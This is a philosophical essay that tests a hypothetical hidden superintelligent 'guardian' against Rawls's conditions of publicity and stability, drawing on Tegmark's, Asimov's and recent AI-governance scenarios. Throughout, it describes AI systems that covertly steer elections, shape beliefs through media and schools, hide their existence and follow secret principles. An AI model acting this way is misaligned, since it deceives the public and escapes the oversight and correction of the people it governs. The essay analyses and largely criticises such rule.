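# Stability for the Right Reasons and Self-Respect in a Society Guided by a Hidden Guardian

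## The hidden guardian and the ideas from Rawls used to judge it

A hidden guardian is a powerful, well-meaning agent that secures a society's order without the citizens knowing that it exists. A society with such a guardian may be just and peaceful, and its citizens may all believe that they govern themselves. One of the fullest accounts of what else a just society needs comes from the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for much of later political philosophy. Rawls did not have hidden guardians in mind, but he held firm views on what citizens should know about the principles they live under, why they should be loyal to just institutions, and what a society owes to their sense of their own worth.

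Suppose a country of thirty million people has free and regular elections and courts that treat rich and poor alike. Most of its citizens are content. Historians credit its sixty years of calm to a good constitution and sensible habits, but a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being or institution, has also been at work in the country's networks the whole time. It has broken up two coups before the plotters could meet. It once kept a bank run from turning into a panic by getting accurate, reassuring accounts to the right journalist. It also arranged for the sponsor of a bill to take the vote from a religious minority to miss a deadline, and the bill died in committee. The AI takes nothing for itself, and no citizen has ever noticed its interventions.

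How troubling this is depends on how the guardian works, so it helps to distinguish a backstop guardian, a steering guardian and a shaping guardian. This distinction was made for this report, and neither Rawls nor the writers on AI discussed below draw it. To illustrate all three, suppose a presidential election ends with a margin of four thousand votes. The loser alleges fraud, a forged recording of an election official begins to circulate, and someone asks a general to occupy the counting centres.

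A backstop guardian acts only if citizens and institutions are about to fail. It monitors the recount, the court hearing and the general's telephone calls. The general refuses and the court confirms the result, so the guardian does nothing. If the general had agreed, the guardian would have kept the army's trucks from starting. Such a guardian could watch over a country for its whole history without ever acting.

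A steering guardian changes the events citizens respond to, such as elections or crises, but leaves their moral convictions alone. It might block the forged recording, or give the general a mild illness that week. It might also have foreseen the crisis in the spring and delayed a few trains to widen the winning margin. In each case, citizens think about elections and force exactly as they did before.

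A shaping guardian covertly forms citizens' beliefs and their sense of justice, which is Rawls's term for a normally effective desire to act as the principles of justice require. It began doing this decades earlier through school readers, television drama and the ordering of the news, and the general has grown up unable to imagine soldiers in a counting hall. On the night, it has as little to do as the backstop guardian. Someone who saw only that night could not tell the two guardians apart, because they differ in where the general's refusal came from.

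A real guardian could mix these pure cases. The line between steering and shaping is also less sharp than the definitions make it. Blocking a forged recording changes what people believe about a fact, and a guardian that does such things for sixty years will have decided which moral questions the public had to face.

Guardians also differ in which principles they follow. In the simplest case, the guardian follows the ones the citizens endorse, so if they believe in equal liberty, it protects equal liberty. But it could secretly follow a different principle, such as maximizing total happiness. For decades nobody could detect the difference, since liberty and general happiness mostly go together. Then the guardian calculates that closing an unpopular sect's schools would please many more people than it would hurt, and the schools lose their funding one by one. Backstop, steering and shaping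 guardians can all be faithful or unfaithful to the citizens' principles, and the election crisis might end the same way in either case.

### Hidden rule in fiction and in writing on AI

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), a physicist's book on possible futures with AI, describes a "protector god" scenario that comes close to the case of the undetected superintelligence. This AI knows and can do nearly everything, and it raises human happiness only through interventions that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. It might have given Hitler a stroke in the 1930s. It could avert an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, or give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. Most of these interventions are steering. The concealment is partial, however, because the AI hides well enough that many people doubt its existence, which implies that others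 believe in it. The secret is complete in only one version, where the AI erases people's knowledge of it.

Tegmark also points out that the protector god has to let some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal it. To stay hidden, it also has to keep human technology well below the level it could provide. So even a perfectly benevolent guardian does less good in secret than it could openly, and the citizens bear that loss without knowing it.

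A related scenario in the same book, the "gatekeeper", has a much smaller aim. This superintelligence interferes only as much as necessary to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. It is indifferent to everything else, including great suffering, so it does not guard a just order. Even with this narrow aim, its methods may not be gentle. The first measure Tegmark imagines for it is spreading ideas that praise human self-determination, and a later one is erasing researchers' memories.

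The concealment is far more thorough in Tegmark's story of the Omega Team, reprinted from the book in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, but the hidden rulers are human. A small group inside a technology company builds an AI, Prometheus, and uses it to take over the world through a web of front companies. The group's news channels first win people's trust, and start to persuade only about two years after Prometheus is launched. Its online courses contain "persuasion sequences", series of videos that each shift a viewer's opinions a little and make them want to watch the next. Prometheus picks the politicians to groom and secures their victories, and almost nobody realises it. This combines steering and shaping, and the Omegas' principles also differ from the ones they advertise. Democracy heads their list of seven public slogans, but their real goal is to erode every existing power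 structure.

Voters in the story tell pollsters that their lives are improving, and many feel more loyal to the Omegas' humanitarian alliance than to their own governments. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) remarks that if a system's own operation forms what people want, then "satisfying revealed preferences shapes people rather than serving them". If a guardian shapes what voters want in this way, their contentment is weak evidence that things are going well.

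The guardian in Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", from *I, Robot* (1950), is less hidden, and hidden in a more interesting way. As Deseret News (2026) summarizes the set-up, supercomputers called the Machines manage the world's economy in 2052, have ended famine and unemployment, and have the trust of the world government, but then seem to start making mistakes. Everyone knows that the Machines exist and what their job is, but not how far that job extends. The head of the world government, Stephen Byerley, suspects that a society opposed to the Machines is ignoring their advice in order to discredit them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks instead that the Machines already allow for disobedience in their answers, and that they use the apparent mistakes to ease opponents out of positions of influence, with as little harm to each as possible.

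When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it answered only that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin guesses that people would be unhappy, and their pride would suffer, if they learned how thoroughly the Machines were guiding them. Asimov gives the secrecy a motive very close to concern for people's self-respect. Calvin adds that the Machines may be taking humanity towards a form of society that people would now resist, in which case the Machines would be guardians with principles of their own.

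Several texts from 2025 and 2026 evaluate benevolent AI power that the public knows about. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes that the leading states jointly build a superintelligence to keep the peace and do little else. The states would settle its duties by treaty, check that its training followed the agreed text, and keep a procedure for amending its goals or retiring it. If a government prepared an invasion, the night watchman would announce that the invasion would fail. It resembles a backstop guardian in function, but it works largely because it is public. A hidden guardian cannot deter anyone, because people do not fear a power they have never heard of. This removes fear of the guardian as a bad motive for obeying the law, but it also means the guardian must wait for plots to form and then thwart them.

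Open rule by an AI has problems too. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tested a superintelligence with a limited public mandate against six conditions, among them legitimacy and accountability, and found structural failures on four. Rost thinks that better institutions might repair two of these. The other two need new theory, and one of them draws directly on Rawls, who held that those who wield political power must justify it by reasons that all citizens can follow. Citizens may be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasons. A hidden guardian does even worse by this standard, because it never offers any. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) objects to AI as a benevolent dictator on the simpler ground that a model's personality, however good, cannot replace the democratic process. That dictator also rules openly, like the one Conn (2017) summarizes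 in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, where everybody knows that the AI runs society and most people approve.

### Justice as fairness

Rawls's theory, which he called justice as fairness, is about the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions taken together, including the constitution, the courts and the system of property. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, Rawls wanted to know whether people can organise a society around fair principles of cooperation that they would go on accepting, so stability was part of the problem from the start.

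To find the principles of justice, Rawls used a thought experiment called the original position, in which people must agree on principles for the basic structure of the society they will live in. A veil of ignorance hides any fact that could tempt them to favor themselves, including their class, race, sex, talents, religion and plans in life. They do know general facts about economics and psychology, and they know that they will want liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions of self-respect, whatever their plans turn out to be. For Rawls, the principles of justice are the ones that "free and rational persons concerned to further their own interests" would accept in this position of equality. The agreement is hypothetical, and its purpose is to show which terms people could agree on if no one were able to rig them.

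Rawls argued that the parties would refuse the principle of the greatest total happiness, because any one of them might turn out to be the person whose lasting loss pays for other people's gains. They would choose two principles instead:

1. Each person has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that is compatible with the same liberties for all. These include the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest.
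2. Social and economic inequalities are just only if they attach to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

The liberties come first, so a government may not trade them away for greater wealth. Fair opportunity comes next, ahead of the benefit of the worst off.

These principles limit what a faithful guardian can do. The first covers political liberty. A steering guardian that settles a close election by delaying trains overrules the voters, however good its reasons, and so violates the citizens' principles while trying to protect those principles. A guardian that only blocks a forged recording is easier to defend, and a backstop guardian that never acts has not overridden anyone's vote.

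Rawls calls a society that lives by such principles a well-ordered society. In a passage reprinted in *A Theory of Justice Excerpts* (2015), he required that it advance the good of its members and also be effectively regulated by a public conception of justice. This means that everyone accepts the same principles and knows that the others accept them, and that the basic institutions generally satisfy these principles and people generally know that they do. The country with the undetected superintelligence seems to meet most of these conditions, since its citizens agree on justice, are aware of agreeing, and have institutions that treat them justly. But they may not know that their institutions are just, because they are ignorant of part of what makes those institutions work as they do. How much they must know depends on the publicity condition, Rawls's requirement that people assess principles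 of justice as publicly known and acknowledged standards. If the guardian secretly follows other principles, the country more clearly fails to be well-ordered, because the conception that the citizens share is then not the one that ultimately regulates their society.

*A Theory of Justice* explained the stability of a just society as if its citizens would come to share one moral outlook. By *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had concluded that people who think freely will go on holding different comprehensive doctrines, his term for religious, philosophical or moral views that cover much or all of life, such as Catholicism and utilitarianism. He therefore recast justice as fairness as a conception for politics alone, which people could support on moral grounds from within their different doctrines, though he wrote in the revised *A Theory of Justice* (1999) that he still accepted the main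 outlines of the original book. For a shaping guardian, this disagreement would be an obstacle it could remove by ensuring that inconvenient doctrines won few followers.

### Two questions

Rawls's ideas raise two questions about the country with the undetected superintelligence. The first is whether its citizens have stability for the right reasons, a modus vivendi, or neither. Rawls wanted a just order to be stable for the right reasons, meaning that it lasts because its citizens support it from informed moral conviction. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, which the parties keep only while the balance of power makes breaking it unprofitable. The second question is whether the guardian harms the citizens' self-respect, roughly their sense of their own worth and confidence in their own plans, if nobody ever finds out about it.

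The answers can differ, because stability depends on what holds a whole society together, while self-respect depends on each person's relation to their own life. If a backstop guardian never acts, the citizens' own sense of justice alone has sustained their order, which therefore has a strong claim to be stable for the right reasons. Yet the citizens mistakenly believe that no one stands over them. If a republic would have fallen in its tenth year without a steering guardian, its order does not rest on the citizens' own strength. But a midwife in the capital, whose sense of her worth comes from the children she has delivered and the regard of the people she works with, has lost nothing obvious, unless being a citizen of a self-governing country matters more to her than she supposes.

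## Publicity: what citizens of a well-ordered society must know

The citizens of the country with the undetected superintelligence know what their constitution says and that nearly all their neighbours believe in equal liberty, and they have seen their courts treat rich and poor alike. They do not know that an AI broke up two coups and stopped a bank run. Whether Rawls could call their society well-ordered depends on what he required citizens to know. He addressed this in several places, and the requirements he gave are not all the same.

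### A condition on principles

In *A Theory of Justice*, publicity is the third of five conditions that principles must meet before the parties in the original position will consider them. The principles must be general, with no proper names or descriptions rigged to fit one person. They must apply to everyone, and everyone must be able to understand and use them. They must be public, they must put competing claims in order, and they must be final, so that no higher standard can overrule them. Rawls defended these conditions by appeal to the role of principles of justice, which is to settle the claims that people make on their institutions and on each other. He did not think that the conditions followed from the meaning of "right" or "moral".

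The generality condition would not by itself rule out a guardian. A principle that gave the last word to one named AI would fail it, as would one that told everyone to serve Pericles. But Rawls allowed that Locke's reason for obeying God passes, because Locke derived it from a general rule that creatures must obey whoever made them. "Whoever is wisest and kindest shall have the last word" has the same form, and it could pick out the guardian without naming it. The difficulty for such a principle is publicity, since citizens who openly adopted it would start looking for the wisest and kindest agent.

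Under Rawls's publicity condition, the parties assume that citizens will know as much about their principles as they would if they had agreed on them together. Two people who sign a lease, for example, both know its terms, and each knows that the other knows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) calls this mutual knowledge, whereas general knowledge requires only that each person knows. Publicity also differs from universality, the condition that everyone can follow a principle. Suppose every citizen privately believes a religious minority should keep the vote, and acts on that belief, but thinks most other people go along only out of fear of the police. Everyone follows the principle, but nobody knows that everyone does. If a politician then proposes to take the vote away, each supporter may keep quiet, expecting to stand alone.

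Rawls found an early form of the idea in Kant, who held that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it is incompatible with publicity. Later in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explained what the publicity condition excludes. Some conceptions of justice might work well if a few people, or even everybody, followed them, as long as this was not widely known. The parties may not choose such a conception. In a footnote, Rawls gave two examples of what the condition rules out. One is the Noble Lie in Plato's *Republic*, a myth meant to reconcile citizens to their ranks by telling them that a god mixed gold into some people's souls and baser metals into others'. The other is the method of the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who rules through a religion he no longer believes in because he thinks that freedom makes people miserable. Rawls's parties choose principles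 in the light of true general beliefs about human beings and their place in society, so a conception that people would accept only because of a myth has no justification.

Neither the Noble Lie nor the Grand Inquisitor quite matches the hidden guardian. The Noble Lie gives citizens a false reason for accepting their principles, but a backstop guardian need never tell anyone anything false. Citizens who accept equal liberty because none of them would risk ending up with less than others have a sound reason, and it remains sound even if an AI is monitoring the general's telephone. The Grand Inquisitor comes closer, because Rawls described the Inquisitor's religion as a prop for a social system that would otherwise fall. A steering guardian's republic may also fall without its secret help, though the guardian supports it by steering events rather than by spreading a creed. A shaping guardian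 that spreads a civic faith it knows to be false does the same thing as the Inquisitor, with better tools. If it spreads only true beliefs, through television drama and the ordering of the news, the footnote does not apply, and an objection needs another basis.

### Guardians with principles of their own

Rawls's remarks on utilitarianism bear more directly on a guardian that secretly follows principles the citizens do not share. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that an enlightened few might rightly act on doctrines they kept from everyone else. Rawls ruled this out while comparing his own two principles of justice with the principle of average utility. He expected a publicly utilitarian society to damage the self-respect of its worse-off members, who would know that other people's gains could justify their losses. A utilitarian might reply that people should then believe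 in equal liberty, if that belief makes them happier. Rawls answered that a utilitarian has to defend utility as the principle that everyone openly accepts and applies, and live with any resulting loss of self-esteem. If people would be happier in a society that publicly lived by the two principles of justice, even parties who cared only about average happiness would have a reason to choose them. Rawls thought it a mistake to call the result utilitarian.

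The guardian that secretly maximizes happiness, and lets an unpopular sect's schools lose their funding, is not running the society its citizens believe they have. It cannot claim to run a well-ordered utilitarian society instead, because no citizen accepts utility as the public standard.

A more careful utilitarian guardian is harder to classify. Suppose it concluded at the start that people are happiest when they believe in equal liberty and nobody ever violates it, and so resolved never to touch the liberties, even those of sects that everyone dislikes. Rawls mentions a similar view held by Richard Brandt, who thought that the best moral code for a society is the one that maximizes average utility, but that the code itself need not mention utility. Rawls did not count this view as utilitarian, since people live by the public code. One could likewise say that the guardian's country is not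 utilitarian as long as the guardian keeps its resolve. But the principles of justice were supposed to be final, and this guardian still treats utility as a higher standard. If its estimates change, it can reopen a question that the citizens believe they settled.

Rawls may not be entitled to forbid secret principles. Kogelmann (2021), in *Government House Moral Theory*, examined the rule that public officials must not hide the moral theories behind their policies. Kogelmann tried to defend the rule with arguments from Bernard Williams, a fierce critic of esoteric utilitarianism, but found that none succeeded and concluded that it lacks a compelling justification. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguished three versions of the publicity condition on moral theories in general and found the usual arguments for them unsuccessful. These criticisms weaken any attempt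 to condemn a guardian simply because its reasons are secret.

They support the guardian less than they might seem to, though. An official who favours a road for utilitarian reasons and defends it in the language of rights still proposes the road in public. Opponents can count the houses in its way, and voters can dismiss the official. When the sect's schools lose their money, the hidden guardian conceals its reason, the fact that anyone made a decision, and its own existence. Kogelmann's *Secret Government* argues more broadly that some opaque institutions are worth having because openness has drawbacks. This also falls short of justifying the guardian, because an institution can work in private without hiding its existence. The American Constitutional Convention of 1787 met behind closed doors, partly, as James Madison explained, so that members could change their minds without embarrassment.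 Americans knew that the convention was meeting, and they argued over its text before ratifying it.

### The three levels

In his later work Rawls asked for much more than mutual knowledge of principles. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, distinguished three levels of publicity that a well-ordered society may reach:

1. Citizens mutually recognise the principles of justice, and they publicly know, or reasonably believe, that their basic institutions actually satisfy those principles.
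2. Citizens mutually recognise the general facts that led the parties in the original position to choose the principles. These are facts of common sense and uncontroversial science, including facts about how institutions work.
3. Citizens mutually recognise the complete justification of justice as fairness, or at least can find it in their public culture if they want to.

Rawls did not expect many people to follow the full justification, and in a footnote he admitted to fantasizing that books like his were known in the public culture. A society that achieves all three levels of publicity meets what he called the full publicity condition.

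Level one has two halves, and the first concerns what citizens know about each other. A backstop guardian doesn't affect this knowledge if it has never acted, but it may if it has. The public in the guarded country never heard of the two coup plots the guardian stopped. People believe that their fellow citizens are loyal to the constitution, and they are wrong about some of them, but the guardian removed the evidence along with the danger. If the police had foiled the plots openly, there would have been trials, and the public would have learned that some citizens were disloyal.

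A shaping guardian does surprisingly well here. In *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021), Kogelmann argued that the main reason to want citizens to know each other's views on justice is social unity, but that a diverse society has great difficulty producing this knowledge. The mechanisms he proposed are, by his own account, deeply imperfect. A guardian that has raised thirty million people to believe in equal liberty, and to expect, correctly, that everyone they meet believes in it too, has solved this problem. The most intrusive kind of guardian can therefore satisfy this half of level one better than an honest government could, which suggests that publicity must have some purpose beyond mutual knowledge of principles.

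The second half concerns institutions. If the guardian has never acted, the citizens' belief that their institutions are just is true, and they have good evidence for it. If it delayed trains in the spring to change the result of a presidential election, the citizens falsely believe that their votes decided the election. But their belief is reasonable, because observers watched the count, a court reviewed it, and no available record pointed to the trains. Since Rawls's wording includes "(or reasonable belief)", this society seems to meet the requirement.

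Citizens' reasonable belief that their institutions are just would not make a society with a fixed election well-ordered, because Rawls also required that the institutions really satisfy the principles of justice, and a fixed election violates the first of them. The case is harder if the guardian only blocks a forged recording of an election official and the vote stands. The institutions then arguably do satisfy the principles, and the citizens reasonably believe so. But their belief is true partly by luck, like that of someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. These citizens may therefore fall short of level one if it requires knowledge, though they meet it if reasonable belief is enough.

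Rawls did not explain the phrase, but it probably had a modest purpose. No ordinary person can check whether a large country's tax system really does the most for its least advantaged members, and experts will disagree about it. *Seeing Justice Done* (Kogelmann 2021) found many ways to understand what it is for people to see that a distribution is just, all with significant drawbacks. If proof were required, no society would count as well-ordered. Accepting beliefs that are reasonable only because somebody has hidden the evidence against them goes further. The rest of Rawls's language suggests that he would not go that far, since he speaks of citizens recognising that their institutions are just, and people can recognise only what is true. On this narrower reading, reasonable belief allows for the ordinary limits of evidence but not for concealment. This reading fits the purpose of the publicity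 condition better, though the text does not require it.

It is also unclear whether the guardian is itself one of the basic institutions. If it is, citizens are ignorant of one of their most powerful institutions, and even a backstop guardian that never acts would violate level one. But Rawls understood an institution as a public system of rules, in which everyone taking part knows what they would know if the rules had come from an agreement. A guardian that nobody has heard of cannot be an institution in this sense, so it stands outside the basic structure, as a foreign power does. Citizens can then still know their institutions, but those institutions don't fully explain how the country runs.

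### General facts and the full justification

Level two seems at first to have nothing to do with guardians. The parties rely on general facts about economics, psychology and politics, and the existence of one AI in one country is a particular fact. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties do not know which society is theirs. So a backstop guardian that has never acted seems to do no harm at this level. The citizens think that the loyalty of ordinary people can sustain a constitution like theirs for sixty years, and in their country it has.

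Steering does cumulative harm at this level, because each intervention leaves a false data point in the country's history. Economists there have noticed that bank runs subside once newspapers print accurate figures, and they teach this to students. Political scientists have a theory about why bills against minorities tend to die in committee. A general who consults the record finds that disputed elections end quietly. They all reason well, but from a sample the guardian has tampered with, so they are wrong about how institutions work and how people behave under strain, which are the kinds of facts level two covers. If they designed a new constitution based on this evidence, they might leave out safeguards that a country without a guardian would need.

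With a shaping guardian, the citizens' mistake is more fundamental because it concerns moral psychology. Rawls's parties know in general terms how human beings acquire a sense of justice, and his account depends on people developing one by growing up under institutions that treat them justly. In a shaped society, school readers and television dramas did much to form the citizens' sense of justice, and nobody can say what the institutions would have produced by themselves. Yet citizens would naturally think they had developed it in the way Rawls describes. Rawls also wanted citizens to believe the general facts for good reasons, and not through illusion or delusion. A shaping guardian might partly meet that demand by filling the school readers with true statements and good arguments. The pupils would then be right about most things and have reasons for what they believed, but they would still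 be mistaken about how they came to care about justice.

Rawls accepted that institutions shape people. He gave publicity an educational role, and expected those who grow up in a well-ordered society to take much of their idea of themselves as citizens from its public culture. Every society does something similar, but in the education Rawls had in mind, the culture that shapes people is in plain view. A pupil who dislikes how a school textbook portrays citizenship can find out which ministry approved it and argue with that ministry.

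The third level is the easiest for a faithful guardian to satisfy. The complete justification of the two principles concerns free and equal persons, fair agreement and related ideas, and it does not mention guardians, so a backstop or steering guardian can leave all of it open to the public. A guardian with secret principles fails this level, because the justification that citizens can look up is for principles that do not finally govern them, and the case for the principle that does is not public.

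Whether a society with a shaping guardian meets the publicity condition depends on what it means for a justification to be available. The guardian could leave the books in print, along with the best criticisms of them, and still ensure that nobody finds the criticisms interesting. Kogelmann (2021), in *Putting the Philosopher in the Model*, notes that full publicity has many interpretations and just as many arguments in its favour, and that insisting on it would change how political philosophers have to work. If a justification is available whenever citizens can get the text, the shaped society meets the condition. If citizens must also be able to read the argument and reject it, the society meets the condition only where the guardian does not interfere with their judgment, which means giving up much of its power to shape them.

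### Testing a principle and testing a society

These results arise partly because Rawls used publicity in two ways. In the original position, it is a hypothetical test of principles. The parties ask what would happen if everyone knew that a given principle governed their institutions, and they reject principles that would do badly under those conditions. The two principles of justice pass this test regardless of what an AI does in a particular country. But in the definition of a well-ordered society, publicity requires actual people to know certain things, and a hidden guardian can cause a society to fail that requirement.

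A defender of the guardian might try to extend the hypothetical test to the guardian's own policy. Parliament could openly debate and pass a law saying that if the constitution is about to collapse, a secret agency may save it, and no official may confirm or deny that the agency exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a real rule of this kind, the Glomar response in American law, in which an authority refuses to confirm or deny that a requested document exists. A general rule permitting such refusals can itself be public without defeating its own purpose, provided that people have openly debated the grounds for refusal and procedural checks are in place. Similarly, the police can announce that they carry out surprise raids without announcing the dates.

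A backstop guardian under such a law would satisfy publicity far better than the one in the example. Citizens would know that rescue was possible and on what terms, and they could repeal the law. But the guardian would no longer be fully hidden, because people would suspect that it was there. The original guardian has no such law behind it. Perhaps citizens would have passed one if asked, in which case the policy could have been public, but this hypothetical consent gives them none of the knowledge that Rawls wanted them to have.

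### Does justice have to be public?

The argument so far has assumed that justice requires publicity, which G. A. Cohen denied in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). His disagreement with Rawls began with pay. Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, so it seems to permit a high salary for a surgeon who will not operate without one. Cohen replied that people who really believed in the principle would not demand the extra money. He thought a just society needs an egalitarian ethos by which citizens consider the least advantaged when they choose their work, with some allowance for their own interests and for unusually hard jobs.

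According to Lippert-Rasmussen's *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice* (2008), Andrew Williams objected that Cohen's reading of the difference principle is unlikely to be compatible with Rawls's commitment to publicity. To judge whether the midwife in the capital lives up to the ethos, her neighbours would have to know whether she could have done more for the worst-off as a surgeon, how much she would have hated it, and how large an allowance she may make for that. They cannot know these things, and she may not know them herself. Williams holds that principles of justice should set demands that are definite enough to follow, that people can work out from the information they have, and that others can see them meeting.

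The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three arguments for this requirement, and they bear differently on hidden guardians. The argument from stability is that people are more likely to support institutions they perceive to be just. This gives no reason to object to a guardian, since a well-kept secret doesn't change that perception. The argument from civic friendship compares citizens to an orchestra, whose members lose a shared good if they cannot hear what the others contribute. A steering guardian is like a sound engineer who corrects the wrong notes before the players hear them. The players hear a fine performance and take pride in it together, although part of it is the engineer's work.

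The argument from political autonomy requires the most transparency. It holds that each citizen has a weighty interest in understanding and endorsing the justification of the constraints they live under, and in being able to see those constraints as the product of other people's compliance with justice. In the guarded country, some of the constraints hold because of the guardian instead. Joseph Raz, and later Steven Wall in a 1998 book, denied that citizens' interest in political autonomy is weighty enough to support the conclusions Rawls's followers draw from it. They were objecting to the related idea that the state may act only on reasons all reasonable citizens could accept, which keeps governments from acting on some sound reasons. If they are right, a hidden guardian can say that averting a civil war matters more than letting everyone see how the peace came about. But Wall's objection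 supports a government that openly acts on sound reasons many citizens reject, and defending one that acts on them in secret takes a further argument.

Cohen replied to Williams that justice can require honest effort even where nobody can check the result. In wartime Britain everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice that was. There were many people whose efforts others could not judge, and some could not tell whether they themselves had done enough. Similarly, a marriage can be unfair because the husband leaves the washing-up to his wife, even if nobody can measure how bad his back is. It would be strange to conclude that there was no duty in either case.

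The examples are persuasive, but defenders of Williams can accept them and limit the requirement to very burdensome duties. Lister's *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) offers a different partial defence, arguing that some duties of justice hold only if others do their part too. People who bear heavy burdens under such a duty have good reason to want assurance that others are complying. A hidden guardian gives them a kind of assurance by keeping the two coups out of the news, but an honest officer may then go on making sacrifices because he believes his colleagues are loyal, when some of them never were.

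The wartime case is also not enough to justify a hidden guardian. Britons in 1940 knew what the common effort was for and that other people were contributing, and were uncertain only about how much. The effort did not depend on their ignorance of who was running the war. Cohen's examples concern principles that are hard to apply, not principles that work only while people do not know about them.

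Cohen's more general claim covers both publicity and stability. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, describes it as the charge that Rawls confuses principles of justice with all-things-considered judgments about which rules should regulate a society. Suppose that justice requires supporting disabled people in exact proportion to their needs, but a government pays everyone in a broad category the same sum because officials can check the category and cannot measure the needs. The flat payment may be the best rule to adopt, but it is still a little unjust, and calling it justice hides what the government gave up to make the rule workable. On this view, publicity and stability are good reasons for choosing rules but have no bearing on what justice is. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Rescuing Justice and Equality* summarizes Cohen as holding that Rawls at best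 gives us rules suitable for regulating society. Johannsen adds that the ultimate principles are needed to justify such rules but are themselves unsuitable for guiding political practice.

Rawls's defenders can answer that a conception of justice exists to let citizens settle claims against each other, so a standard that nobody could use for this purpose is not a standard of justice. Rondel also objects that Cohen's retreat to "justice in its purity" amounts to little more than a report of Cohen's own intuitions, which others can accept or reject. The dispute may be partly about the word "justice", but it has some practical content in the case of the hidden guardian, because the guarded country can do very well by one side's standard and badly by the other's.

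If Cohen is right, a country with a faithful guardian could be just even though its citizens misunderstand what keeps it just. The guardian would have to be a backstop, or steer only by means such as blocking forgeries, because a guardian that picks the president wrongs the voters even if they never learn of it. The country would still not be well-ordered once the guardian's secret work had made citizens' beliefs about one another and their institutions false. Rawls included knowledge of these things in his definition of a well-ordered society, and Cohen's argument is about justice. Publicity would become one value among others, which a guardian might sacrifice for peace, as a government gives up exact fairness for a rule its officials can apply.

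Cohen's position is surprisingly favorable to a guardian who shapes citizens' motives. Cohen holds that justice depends partly on the motives behind people's everyday choices, and a guardian who controlled the school readers could give a whole population the egalitarian ethos within two generations. With that ethos, surgeons would work for ordinary pay and husbands would do the washing-up. Cohen's case against publicity gives no reason to object to such a society, so anyone who does object needs a different argument, about how its citizens acquired their convictions.

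## Stability: what holds a just order in place

Rawls wanted a just society to last through the loyalty that its own institutions produce, so how citizens come by their convictions matters a great deal to his account of stability. *A Theory of Justice* takes its definition of stability from the study of systems in general. A system is in equilibrium when its state will persist unless an outside force disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if a disturbance triggers forces within the system that tend to restore it, and unstable if those forces carry the system further away. For example, a marble at the bottom of a bowl is in stable equilibrium because it rolls back when nudged, while a marble balanced on an upturned bowl is in unstable equilibrium because it rolls off.

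For Rawls, the system is the basic structure of a society, and its justice has to persist. A country can replace its whole tax code and remain stable in this sense if the new code is also just. In *Why Political Liberalism?*, Weithman (2010) contrasts this with what political scientists usually mean by stability. In their sense, a state is stable if its borders and form of government do not change unconstitutionally and most people obey the law. Totalitarian states have met these conditions for long periods. A society is "stably just", in Weithman's phrase, only if it stays just, or nearly so, over time.

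The country with the undetected superintelligence has stayed nearly just for sixty years. Whether it is stable depends on whether the guardian counts as part of the system. Rawls noted that nobody can define an equilibrium precisely without drawing the system's boundary and separating internal from external forces. A guardian inside the boundary gives the country an extremely strong restoring force. If the guardian is outside, the country may be like a steel marble on top of an upturned bowl, held still by a magnet underneath rather than by its own balance.

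Rawls called a system practically stable if it recovers from normal disturbances within a decent time, and he allowed that some shocks are too great for a society to survive. So if a backstop guardian acted once, when a foreign power cut the electricity on election night, that would not show that the country was unstable. Two coup plots by the country's own officers are harder to classify, since ambitious officers are a fairly ordinary hazard. If the country could not have dealt with the plots itself, it was not stable, but perhaps it could have. Because the guardian broke up both plots before the plotters met, nobody knows whether a loyal sergeant would have reported them a week later, and the best evidence about whether the country needed the guardian is lost.

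### Inherent and imposed stability

Weithman draws the boundary of the system around the institutions that put the principles of distributive justice into practice, together with those that publicise the principles and educate people in them. A boundary around everything that operates in the country would include the guardian, and Weithman explains why one that wide would defeat Rawls's purpose. Even the basic structure is too wide, since it can include repressive prisons that a government built because its other institutions could not win enough support. If those prisons counted as internal forces, almost any effective tyrant could call his principles self-sustaining. A conception of justice has inherent stability if the institutions within Weithman's boundary keep the society just through their effects on its members, and imposed stability if a separate power has to make up for what they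 fail to produce.

On this reading, a guardian whose job is to replace missing support is outside the system, whether or not it is secret. The stability it supplied would be imposed even if the country's founders had built the AI openly and described it in the constitution. But a guardian's presence alone does not make stability imposed. When the general refuses to occupy the counting centres and the court confirms the result, the country's own institutions and convictions have restored order, and a backstop guardian that only watched has contributed nothing.

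A shaping guardian is harder to classify as an internal or external force, because it works through schools and television, and Weithman counts educational institutions as part of the system. If teachers raised on the school readers would now freely choose to keep their contents without the guardian, the guardian has built an internal force and could in principle leave. If it has to adjust each new edition to keep pupils from drifting away, stability still depends on an outside force acting through the schools.

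Weithman's distinction also concerns what the restoring force has to overcome. A citizen with a sense of justice may still notice that the hospitals will stay open whether or not she pays her taxes. She does best by cheating if everyone else pays, since she gets the hospitals and keeps the money, and also if nobody else pays, since her payment alone would achieve nothing. If everyone reasons this way and cheats, there are no hospitals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Another difficulty is that just citizens are willing to do their part only if others do theirs, so a rumour of widespread cheating may be enough to stop them.

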